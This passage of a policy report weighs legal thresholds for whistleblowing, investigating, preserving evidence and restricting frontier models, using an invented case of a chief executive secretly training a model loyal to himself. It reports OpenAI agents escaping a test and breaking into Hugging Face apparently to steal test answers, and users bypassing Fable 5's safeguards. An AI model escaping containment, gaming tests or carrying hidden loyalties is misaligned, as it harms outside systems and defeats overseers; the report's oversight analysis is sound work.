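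This suits the invented case far better than SB 53. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, it mentions national security, and the engineer's job title doesn't matter. But in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, want to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the company's failure to deal with it, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The problem is smaller when the chief executive ordered the plot, because his order can hardly count as an appropriate response. But the company could still use this defense if it had opened a token internal inquiry.

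Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill leaves out researchers at independent organisations who test a developer's models but aren't its employees or contractors. Those researchers might be the first outsiders to notice a hidden loyalty. The bill doesn't mention equity either, so an employee who won double back pay could still lose a much larger sum in unvested shares.

The bill had not passed when Gitau and colleagues wrote in July 2026. At that time, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* tracker listed it in the Senate committee that received it on the day it was introduced. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader discussion draft published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte in June 2026, had its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its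 sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A 2019 European Union directive protects workers who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true. It has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

All these standards are low, and they should be. A report by itself does little harm to an innocent company, and few people would come forward if they had to be right. An engineer could have reasonable cause to believe an allegation that an intervener gives a 9% chance of being true, because the intervener considers all the mistaken allegations that look equally good. An agency should therefore not change its own estimate when it learns that the engineer has legal protection.

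### What the European Commission needs to investigate

The EU has the most detailed investigative powers written specifically for frontier models. They are in Articles 90 to 92 of the AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to use them since August 2026. Its AI Office does most of the work.

Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel doesn't have to show that the risk is more likely than not, but it does have to identify the risk, so a bare rumour would not be enough. After an alert, the Commission may use its other powers to assess the matter, but it is not obliged to.

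Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, plus any other information needed to assess its compliance. The Commission doesn't need an alert or a particular level of suspicion to do this. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. To check compliance, it can do so only where the documents have proved insufficient, but to investigate a systemic risk, it can go straight to an evaluation, "in particular" after a qualified alert. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Such access matters a great deal for finding a secret loyalty, because testers limited to queries often miss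 one. Article 92 doesn't mention training data or the chief executive's messages, so the Commission would have to seek those under Article 91.

The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", and a model built to help someone seize power would surely qualify. The difficulty is timing, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the engineer's report concerns the company's next model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its main training run, so the Commission might claim authority before the model's release, but the company would have a reasonable argument that the Commission must wait. Meanwhile, the Commission could ask about the models already on sale in Europe, especially if they were built by the same people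 with the same data.

### American agencies that use graded triggers

The United States has no equivalent for AI developers, but it has long had systems for deciding which allegations inside government deserve an investigation. Three of these systems set noticeably different thresholds.

The Office of Special Counsel uses the most demanding wording. A federal employee is protected when disclosing what he or she "reasonably believes" is evidence of wrongdoing, but the office must find a "substantial likelihood" that the information discloses a violation of law, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a similar problem before it can require the agency concerned to investigate. It has 45 days to decide, and the agency then normally has 60 days to report. Nobody has given "substantial likelihood" a number. If it means anything near 50%, it is about ten times the 5% threshold for an independent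 review in the invented case, and the engineer's report would not meet the office's standard.

The inspector general of the intelligence community, an internal watchdog, acts faster and requires less proof. When an intelligence employee or contractor reports an "urgent concern", the inspector general has 14 days to determine whether the complaint "appears credible". If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven more days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. A complaint can appear credible without being probably true, and the only consequence is that more people with the right clearances read it. The arithmetic supports a similar response to two screenshots.

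The best-known use of this procedure shows how it can fail. On 12 August 2019, a whistleblower complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate his political rival Joe Biden. The whistleblower had not witnessed most of the events. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, made preliminary enquiries and found on the fourteenth day that the complaint appeared credible. The acting director did not forward it within the seven days, because the Justice Department advised that the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity and so could not be an "urgent concern". Congress received the complaint on 25 September, more than six weeks after it was made and only after Atkinson had told the committees it existed.

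The executive branch delayed a complaint about the president by arguing over the definition of its subject, not over whether the complaint was credible enough. An AI developer's lawyers could argue over the definition of "catastrophic risk" in the same way, and a short deadline for judging credibility would not help.

### The FBI's three levels, and the 2016 dispute

The FBI matches its methods to what it knows. The Attorney General's guidelines of 2008 describe three levels:

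- An assessment needs an authorised purpose and a clear objective but no particular factual basis. Agents can search public records, interview people and watch someone in public.
- A preliminary investigation needs "information or an allegation" that a federal crime or a threat to national security may have occurred or may be about to. It allows most methods, but not searches or wiretaps that need a court's approval. It normally lasts up to six months, with extensions.
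- A full investigation needs an "articulable factual basis" that reasonably indicates such a crime or threat. Agents may then use any lawful method, though a judge still has to approve a search or a wiretap.

On 31 July 2016 the FBI opened a full investigation into whether people in Donald Trump's presidential campaign were coordinating with Russia. Days earlier, Australia had passed on a remark that George Papadopoulos, a campaign adviser, had made to its diplomats in May. He had suggested that Russia might help the campaign by anonymously releasing information that would damage Hillary Clinton.

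Two official reviews reached opposite conclusions about that decision. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported in December 2019 that the FBI had an authorised purpose and enough of a factual basis to meet the low threshold. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision. John Durham, a special counsel appointed under the Trump administration, reported in May 2023 that the FBI should not have opened a full investigation on what he called "raw, unanalyzed, and uncorroborated intelligence". He thought it should first have interviewed the people who supplied the tip, searched its own files and asked other agencies what they knew.

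Durham and Horowitz disagreed only about whether the tip justified a full investigation or just a preliminary one. Durham accepted that the FBI had a duty to examine the tip closely, and Horowitz told the Senate in 2019 that Durham had said it was enough for a preliminary investigation. The phrase "articulable factual basis" was loose enough for two experienced lawyers to read it differently.

The level of investigation mattered because the FBI then obtained secret court orders to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser, which a preliminary investigation would not have allowed. Horowitz found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications for those orders. The applications relied partly on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose work Clinton's campaign and her party had indirectly paid for. Horowitz found that Steele's reports had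 played no part in the decision to open the case. An investigation can thus begin with an honest tip and later use material from a rival, so an intervener needs to recheck where the evidence came from before each more intrusive step.

The FBI's case is only partly comparable to an investigation of an AI developer, because the FBI was investigating a campaign in the middle of an election, when a false alarm was unusually harmful. But an agency investigating a chief executive with powerful friends or enemies in Washington would face much of the same suspicion. As written, the FBI's graduated rules are the best of the three American models, because they allow a limited look at a weak allegation and require more evidence for more intrusive methods. If the same dispute arose over a developer, it would be sensible to finish Durham's list of easy checks first, provided that no release or deletion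 was imminent.

### What an authority must show before restricting a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request three kinds of measures from a developer "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its basic duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only where an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one can face the same fines as one that refuses to hand over documents.

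Oddly, Article 93 applies the "serious and substantiated" test to risk-reduction measures but not, as written, to a recall, which would usually hurt the company much more. The Commission must act proportionately under general EU law, so a court would probably expect at least as strong a case for a recall. Still, a company cannot tell from the article how much proof would be enough to take its model off the market. The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, and the Commission can make any resulting promises legally binding. This could quickly keep a suspect model from being released, if the company's negotiators are not themselves under suspicion.

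SB 53 does not give any authority the power to restrict a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The attorney general also receives whistleblowers' reports but has no duty to investigate them, and from January 2027 must publish an anonymised annual summary of them. If the summary records how many reports proved correct, it could provide the first real evidence of how often such allegations are true.

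No federal statute written for frontier AI lets the US government stop a model, although the government has used export-control letters as a substitute. Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

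The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, announced the original version that July, with three sponsors from each party. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, that version already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Her version sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to test models.

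Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Under most laws an agency needs a reason to stop a model, but under a licensing system the developer needs permission to release it, so an allegation could hold up a release before anyone had proved it. Delay would hurt the company much more than the regulator, and an allegation planted the week before a decision could be very effective. A release licence would also not cover a model that the chief executive uses only inside the company.

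The draft SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could block a release if the model seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would help against secret loyalties because a plot is harder to hide when more people have to take part in the work. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the draft would take 18 months to come into force, so until then the Secretary would have that power without most of the testing system meant to inform it.

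All three proposals are mainly about whether a model is dangerous, but a secretly loyal model might look safe. It could refuse to help with bioweapons and pass every hacking test, yet still favour one man when the stakes were high. The strongest proposed powers could be of no use in the invented case unless the final definition of "dangerous" covers hidden loyalties and evaluators look for them.

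### Which triggers would reach the engineer's report

The table shows each law's wording and what it permits. The last column assumes that the engineer works in California, the suspect model is unreleased, and the company already sells other models in Europe.

| Trigger | Step it allows | Who decides | Does it reach the invented case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable cause to believe" there is a catastrophic risk or a violation (SB 53) | Protection from retaliation | A court | Only if the engineer's job involves safety incidents |
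| Reasonable cause to believe a law was broken (Labor Code 1102.5) | Protection from retaliation | A court | Probably, if the report alleges a breach of the company's framework |
| "Reasonably believes" there is an AI violation (federal bill) | Protection from retaliation | Labor Department, then a court | Probably, but it is not law |
| "Substantial likelihood" of wrongdoing | An agency must investigate itself | Office of Special Counsel | No, it covers federal employees |
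| Complaint of urgent concern "appears credible" | Notice to Congress | Intelligence inspector general | No, unless the work is for an intelligence agency |
| "Information or an allegation" of a crime or threat | Preliminary investigation | FBI | Yes, if there is a plausible federal crime |
| "Articulable factual basis" | Full investigation | FBI | Perhaps, after the second report |
| "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk (Article 90) | Qualified alert | EU scientific panel | Doubtful before release |
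| Information necessary to assess compliance (Article 91) | Demand for documents | European Commission | Yes for models on sale, doubtful for the new one |
| Insufficient documents, or a systemic risk to investigate (Article 92) | Evaluation of the model | EU AI Office | Same |
| "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation (Article 93) | Measures to reduce the risk | European Commission | Not on two screenshots |
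| Model judged too dangerous (2026 federal proposals) | Blocking or halting it | Commerce Department | Only if tests reveal the loyalty, and none is law |

An FBI preliminary investigation is the most realistic official response to the engineer's first report. The report would meet the standard of evidence for opening one, but agents would also have to name a possible crime. Seditious conspiracy requires a plan to use force. Fraud seems more likely to apply if the company intends to sell customers a model that secretly serves someone else, although no court has decided such a case. The Commission could send the company its own questions in the same week.

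With the data specialist's independent report, the evidence would meet the threshold for a targeted restriction and might be enough for a full FBI investigation. But none of the laws in the table clearly lets an authority hold back the unreleased model at that point. The company's board could hold it back immediately, because it doesn't have to meet a statutory condition before restricting its own model.

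## What can be done at once to keep evidence and get an independent look?

The engineer's first report, with about a 9% chance of being true, already justifies keeping the records and having somebody independent examine them. Keeping the records comes first, because a reviewer will learn very little once the chat logs are gone. Records can disappear even if nobody is hiding anything, since many companies delete messages and access logs on a schedule, and engineers routinely delete old checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

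### A letter, an order or a seizure

The mildest method is a hold letter, which tells a company to stop deleting material on a given subject. Anyone with a possible legal claim can send one without proving anything. Under US law, a company must already keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, so the letter mainly prevents the company from claiming later that it didn't foresee one.

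In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to Sam Altman to ask that OpenAI preserve evidence. They wrote thirteen days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, taking their facts from news articles and the two companies' statements. They listed eleven categories of material to keep, warned that courts could punish OpenAI for losing any of it, and demanded that the company not retaliate against whistleblowers. They also asked OpenAI to stop running tests of that kind. Some of the categories were very broad. One was everything relating "in any way" to any procedure for making tests safe, which could cover much of what a safety team writes.

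A hold letter leaves the evidence with the company. That was tolerable after the Hugging Face break-in because the break-in was public, it had left traces on Hugging Face's own servers, and nobody had accused Altman of ordering it. In the invented case, a letter to the chief executive would show him which records to delete.

A court order is stronger, because disobeying it is contempt of court, but somebody usually has to start a lawsuit first. US federal judges don't agree on the test for a preservation order. Some ask whether the order is necessary and not unduly burdensome, while others weigh the danger to the evidence, the harm its loss would do, and the owner's ability to preserve it. Neither test depends on who is likely to win the case, which fits the very low threshold for this step.

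A seizure removes the evidence, or a copy of it, from the company's control. US criminal investigators need a search warrant, which requires probable cause. English civil courts can order a surprise search for a private claimant, but they require an extremely strong case and clear evidence that the defendant might destroy incriminating material. The engineer's two screenshots would probably not meet either standard.

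Under the US Stored Communications Act, a government agency can also require a developer's email or cloud computing provider to keep the developer's existing records for 90 days, without going through the developer, and can renew this for another 90. The agency doesn't need a judge's approval or any particular level of suspicion, but it needs further legal process to read the records. This could work against a developer that rents its computers from a larger company, as Anthropic and OpenAI often do. It is less useful against Google, which runs its own. The provider may tell the developer about the request, though a judge can forbid this when the agency returns with a warrant, if there is reason to believe the developer would destroy evidence.

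### Penalties for destroying evidence

In US federal lawsuits, the penalty for losing electronic records depends mainly on intent. If a party was careless, the court can only repair the disadvantage to the other side. But if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the court can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable, or even decide the case against that party. Google, which was sued by the games company Epic, had let employees' chats delete automatically after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them. In 2023 the judge told the jury that it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and Google lost.

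Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation hasn't started, as long as the person had one in mind.

These penalties should worry an executive hiding an embarrassing mistake. They are much less likely to deter someone in the middle of a power grab, who would face a long sentence anyway if he failed and might expect to escape punishment if he succeeded. An assumption about missing records is also little help to an intervener who needs to know what is in a model. The intervener should therefore try to get a copy beyond the chief executive's reach before relying on the threat of punishment.

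### What to keep in the invented case

The table gives rough sizes for a model with two trillion weights. The costs are based on $20 a month per terabyte, about what large cloud companies charge for ordinary storage.

| Material | What it could show | Assumed size | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, with its history of changes | Whether somebody added examples that favour the chief executive | 200 TB | $4,000 |
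| Training code, configurations and job schedules | What the restricted job did, and when | 1 TB | $20 |
| 100 checkpoints | When the model's behaviour changed | 2,800 TB | $56,000 |
| Access logs | Who started the job and who copied the result | 10 TB | $200 |
| Internal messages, including disappearing ones | Who gave the order, and why | 5 TB | $100 |

The total is about $60,000 a month, or $360,000 for six months. Nearly all of it is for checkpoints, which are large because a company needs more than the weights to resume a training run. Keeping only the weights would cut the checkpoint row to about $8,000. If an independent review cost a few million dollars, the six-month total would fit the earlier assumption that preservation does about a tenth as much harm to an innocent company as a review.

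The messages and access logs are the cheapest items to keep and probably the most urgent, since they are the most likely to expire within days. The company should keep everything until the review is finished and the intervener has decided what to do next. If the hold had to be renewed every 90 days, somebody would have to check that it was still needed.

Security is a bigger problem than storage costs. A frontier model's weights would be very valuable to a thief, so sending 100 copies to a regulator's office would be reckless. It would be safer to lock the files where they are and let only someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive unlock them. A digital fingerprint of each file, kept outside the company, would reveal any later change.

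### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The best-known preservation order against an AI developer came from a copyright case and was far broader than the invented case would require. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI over the use of their articles. They argued that conversations users had deleted might show people getting those articles through ChatGPT without paying.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a preservation order in January 2025. According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats*, she suggested that users who heard about the lawsuit might delete conversations to cover their tracks, and she asked why OpenAI couldn't set that data aside and make it anonymous. The publishers later sent her a letter suggesting that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. On 13 May, she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would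 otherwise be deleted" until further notice, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, pointed out that the order covered supposedly temporary chats, as well as output for paying business customers that OpenAI normally kept for only 30 days. The court later clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

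The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider. It said the order would make it disregard legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people, and to businesses, schools and governments. Wang refused two days later, but left OpenAI free to ask again. In June the company took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that no evidence in the record justified such a sweeping order. Stein disagreed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

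That is a weak basis for keeping so many people's private conversations. OpenAI's privacy objection seems right to me. An order that is too broad can harm people outside the case, and the deleted conversations could include medical questions or confessions. Storage was probably a minor cost. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. If each exchange were 5 kilobytes, every conversation from the four and a half months of the order would fill about 1,700 terabytes and cost about $34,000 a month to store. Building a separate, secure system to hold them would have cost much more.

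In October 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs as of 26 September but required it to keep those it had already saved. The court later made OpenAI hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Those conversations dated from before the preservation order, so the publishers' main sample came from logs that OpenAI had kept without being ordered to.

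Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) advises companies in such disputes to propose their own proportionate, privacy-conscious arrangements. An intervener could take the same approach. The engineer's allegation concerns one executive, one training job and a few accounts, so a preservation order could leave out customers' conversations entirely unless customers were already using the suspect model.

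### Who should carry out the review

An independent reviewer needs to collect evidence directly, not just read what the company provides. In the invented case, that means access to the mail server, the job records, the training data and the model's weights. The reviewer can use all of these on the company's own computers, so no weights leave the building.

A law firm can start soonest, because the board can hire one in an afternoon and order employees to cooperate. But the firm's client is normally the company, so the firm may hope for more work from it, and the company can keep the findings confidential as legal advice. After a law firm reviewed the 2023 crisis on OpenAI's board, the company published only a summary. Directors who aren't involved in the allegation should hire the firm themselves and agree in advance who outside the company will receive the report.

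UK financial regulation provides for a more independent review. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets a regulator require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator can approve the firm's choice or appoint the expert itself, and the firm pays either way. The regulator doesn't have to suspect any particular offence. The firm's staff and suppliers must help the expert, and the report goes to the regulator. A similar arrangement would work well for AI developers, but section 166 covers only financial firms. The closest equivalent for AI developers is the European Commission's power to appoint outside experts under the AI Act, subject to the doubts about unreleased models described earlier.

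A US federal judge can appoint a neutral expert or a special master, a person who handles part of a case for the court. The judge's orders back every request the reviewer makes. However, this requires a lawsuit, and the judge normally hears both sides before appointing anyone.

| Reviewer | Who chooses | Who gets the report | Can work start in secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | The board | The board, which can withhold it | Yes, if the directors are discreet |
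| Section 166 expert | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | The regulator, and usually the firm | Only briefly, since the firm must cooperate |
| Court-appointed expert | A judge | The judge and the parties | Rarely |

A law firm working for uninvolved directors is probably the best available choice to investigate the engineer's report in the first week. The firm's lawyers can search messages, but they would need a technical team to test a model. If those directors can't be trusted, a prosecutor will have to obtain the records instead.

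### Keeping the review from the accused at first

Somebody inside the company has to know about the review, if only to give the reviewer access to the systems. The reviewer should choose two or three people who don't depend on the chief executive for their jobs, which may be difficult if he appointed all the senior staff. They could copy the mail and access logs first and leave interviews until later, because every interview increases the chance that he finds out.

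A request for one job's files would reveal the allegation and might identify the engineer. If the reviewers instead lock the records of every restricted job from the past six months, nobody who sees the request can tell which job prompted it. The extra storage is worth the expense if only six people could have seen the suspicious job.

The secrecy should end once the copies are safe, probably within days. The chief executive may be the only person who can explain an authorised experiment, and investigating for a month without asking him would be unfair and inefficient.

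The reviewer should also avoid depending on a single helpful employee. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired around 1 October was the company's point of contact with both METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, during the reviews of the Hugging Face incident. Whatever the reason for the firing, a reviewer who gets everything through one person can lose it all when that person leaves. Separate accounts and a written right to interview staff would reduce that risk.

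### The auditors promised to the White House

Finding a reviewer, agreeing on secrecy terms and arranging access can take weeks. A developer that already employs an outside auditor could skip much of this, and the largest US developers have now promised to hire one.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls worked, and create a board committee to consider the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

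The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

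These auditors will be more useful against careless management than against a plot. Because they check whether controls work, they could expose an executive's power to start hidden training runs long before anyone accuses him of using it. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord doesn't explicitly require the auditor to investigate an employee's allegation. The companies could fix this in the contracts they are now writing. A useful contract would let any employee contact the auditor directly, bar management from dismissing the auditor during an investigation, and name an outside authority for the auditor to inform if the board committee did nothing.

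On 16 November, OpenAI separately promised that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during tests before release, according to Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*. California sued the company the same day.

### How California investigated OpenAI

California's response to the Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example so far of a government taking stronger steps against a frontier developer as it learns more. The allegation was that OpenAI had tested dangerous models carelessly, not that its leaders had misused them or wanted power. The break-in was also confirmed from the start, whereas the engineer's hidden training run may never have happened.

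OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment through a software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its testing. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

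Alabama signed the joint letter on preserving evidence on 3 August. Three weeks later, its attorney general subpoenaed documents under the state's consumer protection law (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). By then, OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a report acknowledging that the models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

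California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation by September, and his office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. By then, it was also known that OpenAI's models had got into government websites in Australia and the United States, and that the company had sent notices about misbehaving models to 100 outside organisations. Bonta still did not say that OpenAI had broken the law. In the statement Duball quotes, he said developers could be liable if they failed to prevent such attacks and that his office would determine whether this had happened.

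California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* presents its facts "based on information and belief", which means the state believes them but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. This is enough to start a lawsuit but not to win one. The most important new fact came from OpenAI, which had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

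The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, a subpoena alone would be a poor way to test the engineer's claim, because the company would resist handing over the internal messages that would contain the evidence.

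California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end what the state calls a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that the whole community shares. It also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be much higher if the court counted a separate violation for every user who saw a misleading promise about safety.

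OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His point about other labs is fair, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into outside systems during tests, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI withheld details from investigators.

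Bonta's sequence was sensible for an incident that had already happened, because he asked more of OpenAI at each step as he gathered more evidence. But 118 days passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the lawsuit, long enough for a chief executive with a hidden training run to finish the model and use it to train another. Even then, a complaint doesn't by itself make a company do anything. Much of the state's evidence also came from OpenAI's own admissions, and an intervener couldn't count on those if the company's leaders were the suspects.

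### When a review becomes a delay

Critics can fairly say that announcing an independent review is an easy way for a company to avoid doing anything. It can decline to comment to journalists while the review continues, negotiate for weeks over access, and hope that everyone loses interest.

Reviews can also delay other investigators. In September 2022, at Donald Trump's request, a federal judge in Florida ordered a special master to review documents that the FBI had seized from his home, and barred prosecutors from using them in their investigation in the meantime. An appeals court soon exempted the classified documents, but did not end the review until 1 December, when it ruled that the judge had lacked the authority to order it. An intervener should therefore never agree to suspend its other work during a review.

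The harm from a slow review depends on how much damage happens each week. At the earlier figure of 5 units lost per week, the probability of misuse needed to justify restricting the suspect model before the review falls from 80% for a one-week review to 50% for a four-week one and 29% for a ten-week one. An intervener who puts that probability at 45%, based on both the engineer's and the data specialist's reports, should restrict the model without waiting if the review is likely to take five weeks or more.

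The engineer's report alone puts the probability of misuse at 9%, and at that level delay by itself doesn't justify restricting the model. A restriction could avert at most 60 units of loss, so the threshold for imposing one can't fall below 25%, however long the review takes. But the way a company delays can be evidence. If the intervener asks only that the company lock the logs of a few training jobs, a guilty company might refuse 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, since complying takes so little effort. A refusal would then raise the probability from 9% to about 38%. If the intervener instead demands every document about the model, a guilty company might refuse 90% of the time, but lawyers for an innocent one might well resist 70% of the time, so a refusal would raise the probability only to about 11%. OpenAI's alleged resistance to California's subpoenas looks more like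 refusing the broad demand, so it is weak evidence of whether the company had something worse to hide.

Deadlines with automatic consequences are the best answer to the objection. The company might have one day to confirm that the records are locked and three days to give the reviewer access, with the first report due after a week. If it missed a deadline without a good reason, the next mildest step would take effect with no further argument. For example, the company might have to keep the suspect model in the laboratory until the reviewer got access, so an innocent company could end the restriction by opening the files.

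Automatic escalation could penalize a company that is late only because a reviewer lacks a security clearance or the files are hard to find. Someone outside the dispute should be able to grant a short extension and give written reasons. The reviewer needs a deadline too, since an intervener who dislikes the company could otherwise keep it under investigation indefinitely. If the reviewer misses that deadline, any restriction should lapse unless the intervener can justify it again, but the hold on the records should continue.

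## When may a developer's models be restricted before the facts are settled?

In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models about a day after hearing that users could get past the safeguards on one of them. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The claim was that outsiders might misuse a product, and nobody accused Anthropic's leaders of misconduct. The case is therefore useful for understanding how a sudden restriction works and what harm it can cause, but it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a claim about a chief executive.

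### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for vetted organisations in a programme called Glasswing, who could use it to defend computer systems.

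Some officials already distrusted Anthropic, which was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for an earlier version of Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Officials considered export controls but held off when Anthropic ended that customer's access, according to an article posted by the Office of Representative Liccardo. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defence, was still pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

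Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned this to White House officials on a call about another matter. At their suggestion, he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

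Amazon was Anthropic's investor and cloud provider as well as its accuser. It had invested at least $13 billion in the company and stood to lose a great deal if the accusation did serious damage, which makes a planted allegation unlikely. Amazon also may not have volunteered the information. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes a report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

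Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Washington time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, Amodei asked for more time and information, and would not commit to a withdrawal. A hurried official might well have taken that as a refusal.

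At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use either model in any country. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. When Amodei realised what the letter would mean, he rang Lutnick. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal.

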